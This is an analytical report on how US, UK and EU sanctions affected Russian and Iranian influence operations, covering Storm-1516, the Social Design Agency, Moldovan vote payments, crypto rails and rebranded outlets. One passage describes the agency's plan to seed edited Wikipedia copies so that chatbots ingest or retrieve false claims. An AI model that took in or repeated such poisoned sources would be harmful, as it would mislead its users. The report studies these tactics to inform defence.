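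Nothing suggests that either company knew who its customer was. For a group of French sites, the operators signed up with at least 43 throwaway email addresses at Gmail, Proton Mail and Zoho Mail. Dougan's real name would not have alerted them either, because the Treasury's announcement listed the CGE and its director, Valery Korovin, but not him. On this evidence, the campaign bought from suppliers within reach of the law, as the argument for sanctions requires, but lost nothing because the listing did not help those suppliers recognise their customer.

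The network also grew in several other directions in 2025:

- At least 141 sites posed as French news outlets, with domains registered between February and June.
- A further site imitated the public broadcaster France Télévisions, and on 24 July it falsely reported that France had sold its stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian politician.
- A fake fact-checking organisation called Truefact had nine addresses, most of them named after a country, and began publishing in July.
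- One new site, with its own TikTok and YouTube accounts, posed as a movement for the independence of the Canadian province of Alberta.
- From March the operators set up mirror sites by attaching the address of one French site to the domain of another, so that the content would survive if they lost the first domain.

Recorded Future calls this a significant expansion, but the comparison with the period before the listing is less clear. Dougan claimed in a slide prepared in November 2024 that he had launched 181 websites that May alone. If so, the 300 sites of 2025 appeared at a slower pace than in the best month before the listing, although Dougan had reason to exaggerate and researchers probably missed some sites in both years. The 2025 total also includes 94 German sites. CORRECTIV had published a list of 102 German-language domains by 23 January, only three weeks after the US listing,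 so the operators had probably prepared many of the German sites before it. These figures show that the listing did not stop the network, but not whether it made the network smaller.

Many of the sites also did very little. By the time of Recorded Future's report, only six of the 35 American ones had carried the campaign's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. Operators register such sites in batches and let them accumulate ordinary articles, so that a false story will later appear to come from an established outlet. Each spare site costs almost nothing, so operators lose little money when they lose one.

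Britain listed the CGE in December 2025, the same month the EU listed Dougan. The fakes continued in February 2026, when a German-language outlet called Anonymous News published a false story linking President Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, attributed the operation to GRU Unit 29155, according to an Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project investigation reprinted by the Odessa Journal. The investigation also found that an impoverished Bulgarian acted as an intermediary for the outlet.

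Between 30 July and 17 August, X accounts that researchers had already linked to Storm-1516 started or helped spread four false stories about the Baltic states, as DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) documents. Hock reports that the campaign was also active before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. On 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reported on fabricated claims about three Democratic Senate candidates.

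Lyndell describes Dougan in this period as largely forgotten, short of money and trying to sell his services to officials who had grown tired of him. In March 2026 he was furious with Roskomnadzor, the Russian regulator, which was blocking Telegram and restricting the VPNs that let Russians reach blocked sites. He threatened to campaign publicly against it, and Korovin warned him that he could end up in prison. The EU had sanctioned Dougan three months earlier, which may have added to his troubles, but Lyndell puts more weight on his low earnings and on Russian censorship, which interfered with his work publishing abroad.

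It is also unclear how much of Storm-1516 depends on Dougan. The leak contains a program that used AI to fill more than 40 sites with thousands of articles in English, French, Ukrainian and Swahili. None of those sites was in German, and CORRECTIV could not establish whether he took part in the campaign before Germany's 2025 election. He denies that he did. Recorded Future thinks the CGE probably prepares most of the targeted false stories, while Dougan's sites provide places to publish them. Even if sanctions drove Dougan out, other people could still invent the stories.

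### Readers are harder to buy than articles

The operation costs little compared with Russia's official media. The Russian government planned to spend a record $388 million on the broadcaster RT in 2026, according to Euromaidan Press, which nonetheless considers Storm-1516 the bigger source of disinformation. RT's budget also pays for studios, journalists and much ordinary programming, so comparing the two by cost per false story would be unfair. Still, if sanctions doubled the cost of CopyCop's servers, the added expense would be negligible for a state that can afford RT.

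A campaign has more trouble finding an audience, since neither a language model nor 300 empty websites can supply the reach that influencers and prominent politicians can. Darren Linvill, one of the Clemson researchers, called the engagement with some Storm-1516 stories "just astounding". His explanation, reported by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), is that influencers made the campaign significantly more effective than Doppelganger. Politicians including JD Vance and Marjorie Taylor Greene have also shared Storm-1516 stories.

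Sanctions can affect this part of a campaign if money changes hands. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two RT employees over a $10 million operation to covertly spread pro-Russian narratives to Americans, according to The Record's *US sanctions Russian and Iranian entities for interfering in presidential election*. Most of the money went through a Tennessee company that paid well-known commentators for videos. Such an operation needs American bank accounts and people who could lose their careers. The RT operation also cost more than 250 times the yearly budget Dougan said he had.

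But many amplifiers may be unpaid. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* (gnidaproject) says that leaked reports from the agency mention 17 to 19 "counterparties" who spread Storm-1516's stories and brought them millions of views. Investigators would have a handful of payments to find if these counterparties were on a payroll, but there would be no payment to block if they shared the stories because they agreed with them or wanted the traffic.

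Adverts are the other way to buy an audience. The large platforms that sell them must obey sanctions law, and AI doesn't reduce what they charge to show an advert to a thousand people. For a campaign without willing influencers, adverts are probably the purchase most vulnerable to sanctions, provided the platform can tell who is paying.

### Paying 130,000 people in Moldova

Some campaigns have to make large numbers of payments. In the autumn of 2024, before Moldova's presidential election and its referendum on joining the EU, a Russian group called Evrazia sent about $15 million to some 130,000 people there, an average of about $115 each. Evrazia was tied to Ilan Shor, a Moldovan oligarch who had fled after a conviction for bank fraud. The $15 million would have covered Dougan's budget for more than 400 years.

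AI can write the messages that recruit people for such a scheme, but it cannot vote or stand in a crowd. The organizers also need a way to pay each recruit, who may talk about the money and leaves a record that the police can use.

Evrazia paid through accounts at Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank that was already under Western sanctions, so further sanctions could do it little more harm. The harder step was turning a balance at a Russian bank into money that a shop in a Moldovan village would take. The EU listed Evrazia in October 2024, less than a week before the vote. The listing could make later payments harder, but much of the money had already gone out.

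Shor then moved into the payments business. His company A7, in which Promsvyazbank has a stake, is behind A7A5, a crypto token that a firm in Kyrgyzstan began issuing in early 2025. Each token stands for one rouble on deposit at Promsvyazbank. Someone in Russia can send money abroad without a Western bank by buying tokens with roubles and sending them to the recipient's digital wallet. The recipient then exchanges them for another cryptocurrency or for cash.

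Dollar tokens can do the same job, but their issuers can freeze them. In March 2025 Tether, which issues the most widely used one, froze tokens held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under US and EU sanctions. A token issued in Kyrgyzstan and backed by deposits in Moscow removes that risk.

The United States sanctioned A7 and the token's issuer in August 2025, Britain sanctioned the issuer the same month, and the EU adopted a ban on dealings in the token that autumn. None of them could cancel the tokens or seize the roubles behind them, but they could make exchanges wary of accepting A7A5, because an exchange that does so risks losing its access to dollars. If fewer exchanges take the token, holders get a worse rate, and more of the money goes on fees before it reaches anyone in Moldova. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because A7A5 mainly serves Russian companies that trade abroad,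 so its total volume could rise while influence payments became more expensive, or fall while they became cheaper.

Governments can put pressure on the same exchanges without sanctions. KrebsOnSecurity's *Russia's War on Ukraine* reports that Canadian regulators fined Cryptomus $176 million in October 2025 for breaking anti-money-laundering law, and that the payments platform supported dozens of Russian crypto exchanges. Measures like this matter much more to someone who has to pay 130,000 people than to Khoroshevsky, who had to pay Dougan.

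### Why ransomware gangs have more to lose

Like influence contractors, ransomware gangs work from Russia, change their names and ignore Western courts, so they look like a good guide to how sanctions can affect those contractors. The gangs lock victims' files and demand money to release them, so their income comes from companies, hospitals and councils that have to obey sanctions law. Once the United States sanctions a gang, an American victim that pays it risks a penalty on top of the ransom, and the victim's insurer and negotiators have reason to refuse to help.

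US sanctions on the Russian gang Evil Corp, for example, put its revenue at risk even though its members stayed safely in Russia. After it was listed in December 2019, the gang repeatedly changed the ransomware it used, apparently so that victims would not realise whom they were paying. Hiding its identity also had a drawback, because a ransomware gang relies on its reputation for unlocking files after payment.

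An influence contractor gets its money from its own government. The CGE needs only the attention of the Americans it deceives, and what it buys from Western firms is cheap and available elsewhere. RT's operation in the United States was more vulnerable because it had to get $10 million to Americans who could refuse the money.

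## The Social Design Agency under sanctions, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 the Social Design Agency (SDA) had spent more than three years under sanctions, and two leaks of internal files cover most of that time. The agency is a much larger business than Dougan's. These are the main listings:

| Date | Imposed by | Main names |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | EU | The SDA, its partner company Structura, three other organisations and seven people |
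| March 2024 | United States | The SDA |
| October 2024 | Britain | The SDA, Structura, ANO Dialog and three senior figures |
| May 2026 | Britain | 49 more SDA employees |
| November 2026 | EU | The SDA again, under a second regime, and 24 employees |

### From the first clones to the American listing

In spring 2022 Ilya Gambashidze, the political consultant who runs the SDA, discussed a propaganda campaign in the West with Sergey Kiriyenko of the presidential administration. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet, obtained hacked correspondence showing that the Kremlin decided that summer to work in five European countries. By September, *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado et al., 2022) had identified copies of at least 17 news outlets, including Bild and The Guardian, filled with fake articles, videos and polls. Early in 2023 the SDA began a second programme, the "Ukrainian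 counter-campaign", for which its staff forged orders from Ukraine's Defence Ministry.

The EU first listed the agency under its Ukraine regime, which Science Feedback's *Flagged and Ignored* describes as covering threats to Ukraine's territorial integrity. New projects followed within months. At an agency meeting in September 2023, Sofia Zakharova, the Kremlin official who supervises the agency, praised "our new team" for inventing a child-abduction story that Americans had published. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) quotes the remark from the minutes, which were among thousands of files leaked from the agency's servers in 2024.

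From at least December 2023 the SDA was almost certainly also running an operation that Recorded Future (2024) calls Undercut. It promoted similar stories to the same audiences as Doppelganger, but with separate infrastructure, accounts and methods of distribution, so a hosting company that cut off one operation would not have affected the other. The SDA may have separated them for that reason, or it may just have had the money and orders for a second operation.

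The United States sanctioned the agency in March 2024, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. An SDA report in the leak claims that the agency's bots posted 33.9 million comments between January and April 2024. The published figure is a single total, without the monthly breakdown that might have shown a change after the US sanctions.

### Quotas, polls and publicity

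That total works out to about 280,000 comments a day. The agency's records list only eight human "commentators" and a "bot farm operator", so software must have posted nearly all of them. Nobody knows how many were read. The same report also claims nearly 40,000 pieces of social media content, among them about 4,600 videos and 2,500 memes and other images.

Staff worked to quotas. One project for Germany and France required 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments on articles. Commentators received short instructions, such as to write as a 38-year-old German woman who wants to stop spending money on Ukraine and return to cheap Russian energy. Almost the same instruction exists for a 38-year-old American and a 38-year-old Pole. A language model could follow such instructions, which suggests that the SDA could easily replace the commentators.

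The SDA also set itself targets in opinion polls. In Germany, it wanted the far-right Alternative for Germany to poll at 20% and 55% of Germans to be unwilling to sacrifice their well-being for victory over Russia. In France, it wanted 20% for the National Rally and more than 44% on the question about sacrifice. Inflation, migration and the parties' own campaigns affect all these numbers, so the agency could take credit for changes it did not cause. In a document written after the European elections of June 2024, it declared "a serious success" on social networks because the far right had gained seats. It also warned there that such gains might not help Russia, since Italy's Giorgia Meloni supports Ukraine.

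James Pamment and Darejan Tsurtsumia of Lund University examined more than 3,000 of the leaked documents for *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, published in May 2025. They conclude that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact, and that countermeasures did not have the intended effects, because the SDA exploited them to strengthen its position. The countermeasures included exposure by researchers and journalists as well as sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the SDA benefited from the sanctions themselves.

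Publicity helps a contractor like the SDA because its client can read Western newspapers but cannot observe whether a German voter has changed her mind. In the 2026 leak, a report on an operation in Paris ends with a long list of press articles about it. In a chat with Zakharova about an operation in Germany, a colleague wrote that "Deutsche Welle is writing about us". Reports on two false stories also tracked the fact-checks and how far they spread. A sanctions announcement that calls the SDA a central instrument of the Kremlin could help the contractor in the same way.

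The agency's budget is unclear. LiberoReporter (2025), an Italian news site summarising the Lund assessment, puts the funding of the wider Russian system of agencies, non-profits and contractors at more than €600 million a year, of which the SDA receives only part.

### Autumn 2024

Within about two months, reporters published the first leak about the SDA, the US Justice Department seized some of its domains, suppliers in Europe cut it off, and Britain sanctioned it on 28 October. The Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, promised to "constrain the Kremlin".

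According to the UK government's *UK sanctions Putin's interference actors*, the SDA had built at least 120 sites that imitated news outlets and government bodies. It had considered buying views because its bots and fake sites got so little interaction. A government announcing sanctions has some interest in making its target look clumsy, but the Lund researchers' view of the campaign's impact is consistent with its account.

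Counts of posts on X cover the weeks after the British listing. The campaign used one group of X accounts to publish posts and another to amplify them, as CeMAS (2024), a German research centre on extremism and disinformation, describes. Nazari and Frühwirth, in *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions*, identified 959 Doppelganger posts between 3 November and 4 December:

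- From 3 to 10 November the accounts posted about 18 times a day.
- They then went almost silent for two weeks.
- On 24 November they posted more than 200 times.
- From 25 November to 4 December they averaged 62 posts a day.

Posting more than tripled between the first week and the last ten days, after Britain acted. But the same group of researchers had collected about 1,300 posts from June 2024, or some 43 a day if they cover the whole month. On that basis, the November period's average of 30 a day was almost a third lower. June was also the month of the European elections, when the SDA had more reason to post. These figures aren't enough to determine whether the listing had any effect, but they show that it didn't end the campaign on X.

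For several months, the accounts kept posting links that led nowhere because the system that forwarded readers to the cloned sites was broken. The links began working again at the end of November, at first only on phones. By December, the system was sending everyone to the cloned sites, including people outside the target country, whom it had previously sent to a page of gibberish to hide the campaign.

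Sanctions probably did not cause much of this breakdown. The links were failing before Britain listed the agency. In October a Ukrainian provider cut off most of the campaign's links on X after a CORRECTIV journalist asked about its customer, The Insider reported. The EU and US listings had been in force for months by then without prompting the provider to act.

The SDA also kept obtaining new domains. Someone registered a fake Der Spiegel domain on 29 November, a month after the British listing, through a registry headquartered in London. X counted 4.1 million views for the 959 posts, or about 4,300 each, but Nazari and Frühwirth consider the number unreliable because the SDA may use bots to meet its targets.

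### The Kremlin questions its contractor

The 2024 leak caused the agency trouble that no sanctions listing is known to have caused. It included notes from closed meetings with Kremlin officials. That December, Zakharova drew up questions for Gambashidze and for Nikolay Tupikin, who was responsible for information security. According to gnidaproject's translation of the questions, which came from the second leak, she wanted to know why Gambashidze had taken notes, whether he had planned to share them, and whether either man worked for a foreign intelligence service.

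In June 2025 a colleague of Zakharova reported plans to disconnect the webcams and microphones in office laptops and switch to Russian-made VPN services. He also told her that he had seen less of Gambashidze in the office lately, which suggests that someone was watching him, according to Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. Such precautions slow an organisation down, but the Kremlin kept employing the SDA, which continued to plan new work.

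### How far to trust the second leak

The second leak, which became public in spring 2026, contains 73 files dated between May 2023 and April 2026. In the Bloomberg investigation *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) report that European officials and researchers think the files are genuine. Bloomberg also used historical records of internet addresses to confirm that the 42 websites visible in screenshots of the operators' publishing system had existed. Almost all of them shared one internet address in Russia.

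Even a genuine file may not come from the SDA. Most of the files carry no SDA logo, and the chats took place on a server that presidential officials and at least one other contractor also used. This matters most for the files on vandalism, which describe how people left pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris in September 2025, threw green paint at the city's synagogues that May, and blocked the exhaust pipes of hundreds of cars in Germany to discredit the Green Party. Blau (2026), in *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*, attributes the attacks on the mosques and synagogues to the SDA. But gnidaproject thinks the person who discussed the attacks with Zakharova was probably from the GRU, and Laine and colleagues say the author of a given file is often unclear. The attacks are therefore poor evidence that the SDA had expanded into sabotage.

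The reach figures have a similar problem. One report estimates that a false story about President Zelensky buying his mother a flat in Dubai could have reached 86 million views, but RFE/RL could not verify the estimate. If gnidaproject is right that the team behind Storm-1516 wrote the report, the SDA can't take credit for the story's audience either.

### The plans for 2026

A file called "Projects 2026" lists eight projects. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* includes a full translation and a warning that the targets and claimed progress come from the agency itself.

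| Project | Audience | Main monthly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fake think tank | Four sites, in English, German, French and Spanish | 230 texts, 300 social media posts |
| Opinion-leader circles | Followers of 10,000 monitored accounts | 2,000 messages placed on social media |
| Opinion tracker | France | 1,000 reposts from 100 opposition figures |
| Knowledge base | Germany | 100 edited articles, 500 rounds of chatbot "training" |
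| AI News | France | 90 videos, each adapted for six platforms |
| Russian Wave | Russia, Germany and France | 400 articles and news items, plus 800 translations |
| Yerevan First | Armenians, especially voters living in Russia | 400 articles and news items, 10 videos |
| Knowledge base | Armenia | 100 edited articles, 500 rounds of chatbot "training" |

The texts and translations total more than 1,800 a month. Even with AI to write them, the SDA would need people to choose the topics and check the results. For AI News, the SDA planned satirical bulletins presented by AI characters.

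The two knowledge bases are copies or near-copies of Wikipedia. According to the file, the German one already held more than 200,000 pages and the Armenian one more than 50,000. Editors would rewrite only the most-read pages, then push them up the search rankings through "behavioural factors", which probably means faked clicks and visits. The Armenian proposal included invented crimes attributed to a leading politician and a promise of 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

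The plan to "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles is vaguer. An outsider can't retrain a commercial chatbot, but its developer may collect the pages as training data, or the chatbot may find them when it searches the web for an answer. Either way, readers would see the false claim without paying much attention to the site's name. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that chatbots might resist this in English but are more vulnerable in smaller languages, because developers employ fewer people who can spot manipulative sources in them. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that such copies would last, since they need many editors to keep them up to date. The need for editors is a serious obstacle to attracting human readers, but perhaps a smaller one if only software needs to find the pages.

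These plans are hard to disrupt with sanctions. The agency can copy Wikipedia for free, run the sites from Russia and pay its editors in roubles. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) documents how the agency previously bought adverts on Meta's platforms, which required an American company to take its money. But the agency may have changed its methods because more people now ask chatbots for their news, rather than because of any sanctions listing.

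### Hungary, Armenia and Israel

The SDA and its partners worked on at least two elections in 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Kremlin launches covert operation to help Orbán win election* (2026), which draws on The Insider's reporting, names Structura as the Kremlin's main contractor for Hungary's parliamentary election in April. The campaign, which failed to keep Viktor Orbán in power, used cloned Western media and told Hungarians that a victory for Péter Magyar, the opposition leader, would raise prices and draw them into the war against Russia.

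The British government accused the SDA of planning to set up pro-Russian organisations in Armenia and bring pro-Russian politicians to power there. The agency reported to the Kremlin on Yerevan First, a website that attacked Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan before the election of 7 June. Bloomberg also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, registered in January, that match the leaked plan. The plan called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and a company registered in Delaware with a Turkish office hosted one of the sites. Pashinyan won decisively, and the provider suspended the sites two days after the vote without explaining why.

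The two defeats are weak evidence about the SDA, and weaker still about sanctions, because nobody knows how many votes the campaigns changed.

In the leaked files, the SDA proposed a research institute in Haifa with three Israeli founders, because it believed that its stories lacked a respectable source for journalists to quote. The first six months would cost 8.8 million roubles (about $125,000) for items such as offices, registration, equipment and salaries, plus about 3 million roubles a month for content and promotion. Nothing in the files suggests that anyone set it up. The institute would have needed a bank account and employees outside Russia, and a sanctions listing could have made both harder to get, but the reason it never appeared is unknown. The Insider found in October 2026 that the SDA used other organisations in Israel that posed as independent experts.

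### Sanctions on the commenters

In May 2026 Britain began to sanction the agency's junior staff in large numbers. The British foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (FCDO, 2026) includes a social media analyst, a writer and editor, and at least eight social media commenters, as many as the agency's records listed in 2024. By then the UK Government had sanctioned 63 employees besides the three senior figures. It also sanctioned Caspian 2030, which it calls a new SDA vehicle.

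Besides having their assets frozen, the employees can't enter Britain, run a British company or use British trust services. Social networks, internet providers and app stores must take reasonable steps to keep British users from seeing content that these employees provide. This last measure addresses commenters' work more directly than a freeze does, but commenters post under false names, so a platform has to know which accounts are theirs.

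The EU's second listing, in November, covers mostly the same employees. It places the SDA under the regime for Russian operations against the EU, whereas the 2023 listing concerned the war in Ukraine. Martin reports that the practical effects are similar, but that the new regime would also let the EU ban transactions involving physical infrastructure such as servers and network equipment. A ban on a particular server could help if the SDA rented it through a front company, because the ban would apply whatever name was on the contract. It would have little effect on a server in Moscow that no European company supplies or maintains.

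The EU's entries also make it hard for banks to identify the people listed. The Insider's *Half of the Russians in new EU sanctions package listed with incomplete* (2026) found that 29 of the 30 people were listed without a passport number and 16 without a date of birth. One SDA employee appears as Elena Grigoreva, with no patronymic, the middle name that Russians take from their father. Russia's business register contains 1,361 current and former sole traders called Elena Grigoryeva, the usual spelling, and a bank has little information to work out which one the EU means. Some entries give user IDs on the Russian social network VK, but these are of little use to a bank.

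There is no sign that anyone has left the SDA because of a listing, and some senior people stayed. Britain sanctioned Andrey Perla in October 2024, but The Insider found that he helped coordinate disinformation in Armenia before the 2026 election, and in November the EU called him the agency's "chief ideologue". The EU listed Zakharova in December 2024, and the Council says she still helps oversee the agency's daily work. These two are probably not typical, because Zakharova is a state official and Perla's career depends on this kind of work.

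Junior staff may have more to lose, but much less is known about them. The leaked files end in April 2026, a month before Britain listed the commenters. In November the EU still described 22 of the employees on the British list as working for the SDA. But the EU may have relied on older documents, so this is only weak evidence that they stayed.

### Did sanctions fail, or did they make the work worse?

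Those who think sanctions failed can point out that since 2023 the SDA has added Undercut, built more cloned sites and planned encyclopedias in two languages. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the cloned-media network as operating continuously from 2022 through 2026. This is strong evidence that the listings did not stop the agency.

It is weaker evidence that the sanctions had no effect. Comparing the 17 cloned outlets in 2022 with the 120 sites in 2024 may overstate the growth, because the first figure is the number of outlets copied and the second is the number of websites, several of which may copy the same outlet. The Kremlin may also have wanted more from its contractors as the war went on.

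On the more favourable reading, sanctions made the work costlier and worse without reducing the state budget that funds it. EU DisinfoLab (2024) wrote that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" Doppelganger. The months of dead links, the low engagement and the effort to hide the new sites fit this description. EU DisinfoLab also points out that each exposure uses up researchers' limited budgets, while the operators seem to have plenty of money.

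But other causes better explain most of the known damage than the sanctions listings do. Suppliers cut the SDA's links after journalists contacted them, and the new security rules followed a hack. Engagement may have been low from the start. The SDA would have wanted to hide its role in Armenia even without sanctions, since Armenian voters might distrust an encyclopedia from Moscow. The listings may still have contributed, for instance by making a provider quicker to drop the SDA once someone had identified it.

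The evidence that the SDA's work suffered is therefore stronger than the evidence that sanctions were responsible. In their reports on the leaks, Delfi, Bloomberg and RFE/RL do not quote any supplier's refusal, middleman's invoice or resignation letter that mentions a sanctions listing.

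## How listed outlets and companies return under other names

The SDA has kept its name while under sanctions, but other operators change names or web addresses, sometimes within a day. These changes weaken a listing more when the operator returns quickly and loses little in the meantime.

They come back in four main ways:

- A company renames itself but keeps its managers, staff and work.
- The people behind a listed outlet close it and open a successor with a new brand.
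- A blocked outlet copies its pages to another web address, called a mirror site.
- Another outlet, which is not on a sanctions list, republishes the listed outlet's material.

A renamed company is usually the same company in law, so an asset freeze on it continues without a new decision. The freeze covers a successor only if a listed party owns or controls it, or if a government lists it too. Mirror sites concern internet providers more than banks, because they create a new address to block without creating a new customer for a bank to check. A site that republishes a listed outlet's material may have no contract with the outlet, in which case there is no payment between them to stop.

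### An Iranian company with three names

In February 2019 the United States listed Net Peygard Samavat, an Iranian company that supported the electronic warfare and cyber arm of the Revolutionary Guard. The company had taken part in a campaign to plant malware on the computers of current and former American counterintelligence agents, according to government statements reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians for Election Interference* (2024). It then renamed itself Emennet Pasargad and ran an operation against the 2020 US presidential election. Its staff sought voter data on state election websites, sent threatening emails and circulated a fake video implying that people could cast fraudulent ballots. They also broke into the publishing systems of several American media companies and could have planted false stories there if the FBI had not stopped them.

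The Treasury listed the company under its new name on 18 November 2021, about 33 months after the first listing. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Iran Cyber Actors* (2021) stated that the company had rebranded to evade sanctions, but the Treasury's 2024 statement qualified this with "presumably". The first listing had also exposed the company as a hacking operation, which alone would have been enough reason to change its name.

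Those 33 months probably made little legal difference, because the first freeze still applied and the Treasury had also listed the company's manager, Mohammad Bagher Shirinkar, in 2019. But a foreign firm that checked the name Emennet Pasargad against the American sanctions list before November 2021 may well have found nothing.

In October, the FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024) disclosed that the group had since taken a third company name, Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that this company is legally registered in Iran, that the group has used it since mid-2024, and that it handles finance and staff matters. Even a covert group needs some legal entity to pay wages. The group's other names, such as Cotton Sandstorm and Haywire Kitten, are labels from security companies, so a long list of aliases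 doesn't mean that the group has rebranded as many times.

In September 2024, some months after the switch, the United States listed six more of the group's employees and still described them as working for Emennet Pasargad. The old company name doesn't weaken those listings, because people can't change their names as easily as companies can, but it is much less clear what any of the employees lost. The group stayed active under its third name. In July 2024 it attacked a French provider of display screens to show montages denouncing Israel's participation in the Olympics, and SC Media's *New attack techniques utilized by Iranian cyber group Emennet Pasargad* lists generative AI among its newer tools. A contractor whose customer is the Iranian state can change its name with little more than paperwork, whereas a hosting firm such as Stark Industries, which moved its business to new brands around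 its EU listing in 2025, has to bring paying customers along.

### Euromore and Golos, then Euroview and Govorit

Golos and Euromore were news sites for Russian speakers in Europe. Golos started in 2014, and Euromore's web address dates from 2017. The sanctions research company Kharon (2024) found that the two shared a Brussels address and a phone number and had large followings on Telegram, Facebook and X. Many of Golos's contributors came from the circle of Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician. Television channels linked to him went off the air in Ukraine in 2021.

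Britain listed both outlets on 9 December 2025, and the UK Government says they then "ceased their regular operations". The listing's role is clearer here than in the SDA's case, because Euromore removed everything from its website except one article complaining about Western sanctions on propaganda media. It is less clear how the listing had this effect. British law doesn't bind a Belgian publisher or its Belgian suppliers, so the owners may have dropped two damaged brands before anyone stopped doing business with them.

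Golos reappeared in January 2026 at govorit.eu as "Govorit Evropa" ("Europe Speaks"), according to Korol's investigation for the Ukrainian site Texty, *Dozens of familiar names on one site. Viktor Medvedchuk's propagandists reappear* (2026). If Golos stopped on the day it was listed, it was gone for three to eight weeks. Britain listed the successor, as Govorit, on 11 May, 153 days after the first listing and at least 100 days after the new site appeared. The next day, Govorit moved to govorit.tv.

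The UK government's *Sanctions Notice Russia 11 May 2026* (2026) identifies Govorit only by its name, the ordinary Russian word for "speaks", and its address, govorit.eu. The outlet remained under sanctions after it moved to govorit.tv, because Britain had listed the outlet and not just its address. But a British internet provider that blocked govorit.eu would have missed the new address the next day.

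By October govorit.tv credited 80 authors, and Korol recognised among them almost everyone who had spent years on the channels linked to Medvedchuk. The most prolific was Mykola Azarov, a former Ukrainian prime minister who fled to Russia in 2014, with 2,171 pieces. That would be seven or eight a day if they had all appeared since January, so the site has more likely brought over Golos's archive or turns short posts into articles. Kharon had already found Golos reposting Azarov's social media comments as opinion columns in 2024. The list therefore shows that the same names returned, but not that 80 people kept working for a sanctioned outlet, because an editor can republish people's posts without their agreement.

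The EU and Britain treated Euromore's change of name to Euroview differently. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643 concerning restrictive measures* (2026) lists Euromore "a.k.a. Euroview", gives both web addresses, and notes that the old one refers visitors to the new name. The listing took effect on 21 April 2026, as Giannetti (2026) reported in *Russia: EU blacklists Euromore and Pravfond*. Twenty days later, Britain gave Euroview a separate entry, with a London address and phone number.

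So the EU treated Euroview as Euromore under a new name, while Britain treated it as a new outlet. The EU's entry is more useful to a bank because it shows both names together. Britain's entry for Euroview does not mention Euromore, although the UK government's *Russia list of designations and sanctions notices* has fields for aliases and parent companies. The connection appears only in a separate policy paper. An advantage of Britain's approach is that Euroview would still have to secure its own removal from the list if Euromore were removed. The London address could also matter, because British law would directly bind anyone who works there, but it may be only a mailbox.

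### RT and Sputnik's mirror sites

The EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in March 2022. On 6 March RT registered swentr.site, a mirror of rt.com whose name is "rtnews" spelled backwards. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network, attempting to shape Ukraine’s image* (2026) found that several European internet providers blocked rt.com, but that the mirror, which uses the same IP addresses, still opened throughout the EU.

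The German Marshall Fund's *Catch Me If EU Can* gives the fullest count of such copies. It examined every link that RT's and Sputnik's official X and Telegram accounts posted during 2024 in Arabic, English, French, German, Portuguese, Serbian and Spanish. It found a combined total of 308 links to mirror websites, duplicate or near-duplicate accounts on the two networks, and podcasts on popular streaming services. The count excludes copies that the official accounts never linked to, and it doesn't measure how many people visited.

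The researchers found many such links in German, Spanish, English and French, but far fewer in Arabic, Serbian and Portuguese. RT and Sputnik are not blocked in Serbia, Brazil or the Middle East, so they have little need for copies there. This difference is good evidence that the ban makes the two outlets do extra work in Europe, although registering a domain or opening a Telegram channel takes little effort.

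Copied accounts were most common on Telegram, where some posts contained a link that added users to a replacement channel without their having to search for it. At least 34 channels belonged to individual RT Arabic journalists, and users in the EU could still follow these after losing access to the official channel. Sputnik's podcasts appeared on Apple and Spotify, and some did not mention Sputnik in their titles or descriptions. Listeners to *African Currents* learned who made it only from the host's introduction.

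Mirrors serve people who already want RT and will follow a link to it, but the ban still keeps RT from people who would have come across it while looking for something else. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, answered reports about the mirrors by saying that nobody could find RT or Sputnik "by accidentally switching channels" and that search engines did not show them. Spravdi, a Ukrainian government centre that monitors disinformation, reported her remark in *Sanctioned propaganda sites of Russia continue functioning in Europe under new names*. Jourová had an interest in defending the ban, but DFRLab found in April 2026 that Google search still did not return the two outlets' websites. The loss of chance visitors also fits the fall in web traffic that Colley reported after the ban.

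### Republishing by the Pravda network

The Pravda network takes items from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates them automatically and posts them on more than 150 websites in over 80 languages. The French agency Viginum exposed the network in 2024, naming it Portal Kombat, and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. A European reader who can't open RIA Novosti may therefore read the same report on a Pravda site in Dutch or Romanian.

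By March 2026 the network's five biggest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. The EU has banned RIA Novosti, Lenta and RT from broadcasting. It has sanctioned the director of TASS but not the agency itself, and it has sanctioned a correspondent at Komsomolskaya Pravda. The network mixes banned material with reports that a European website may lawfully carry, so a provider can't assume that every page breaks the ban.

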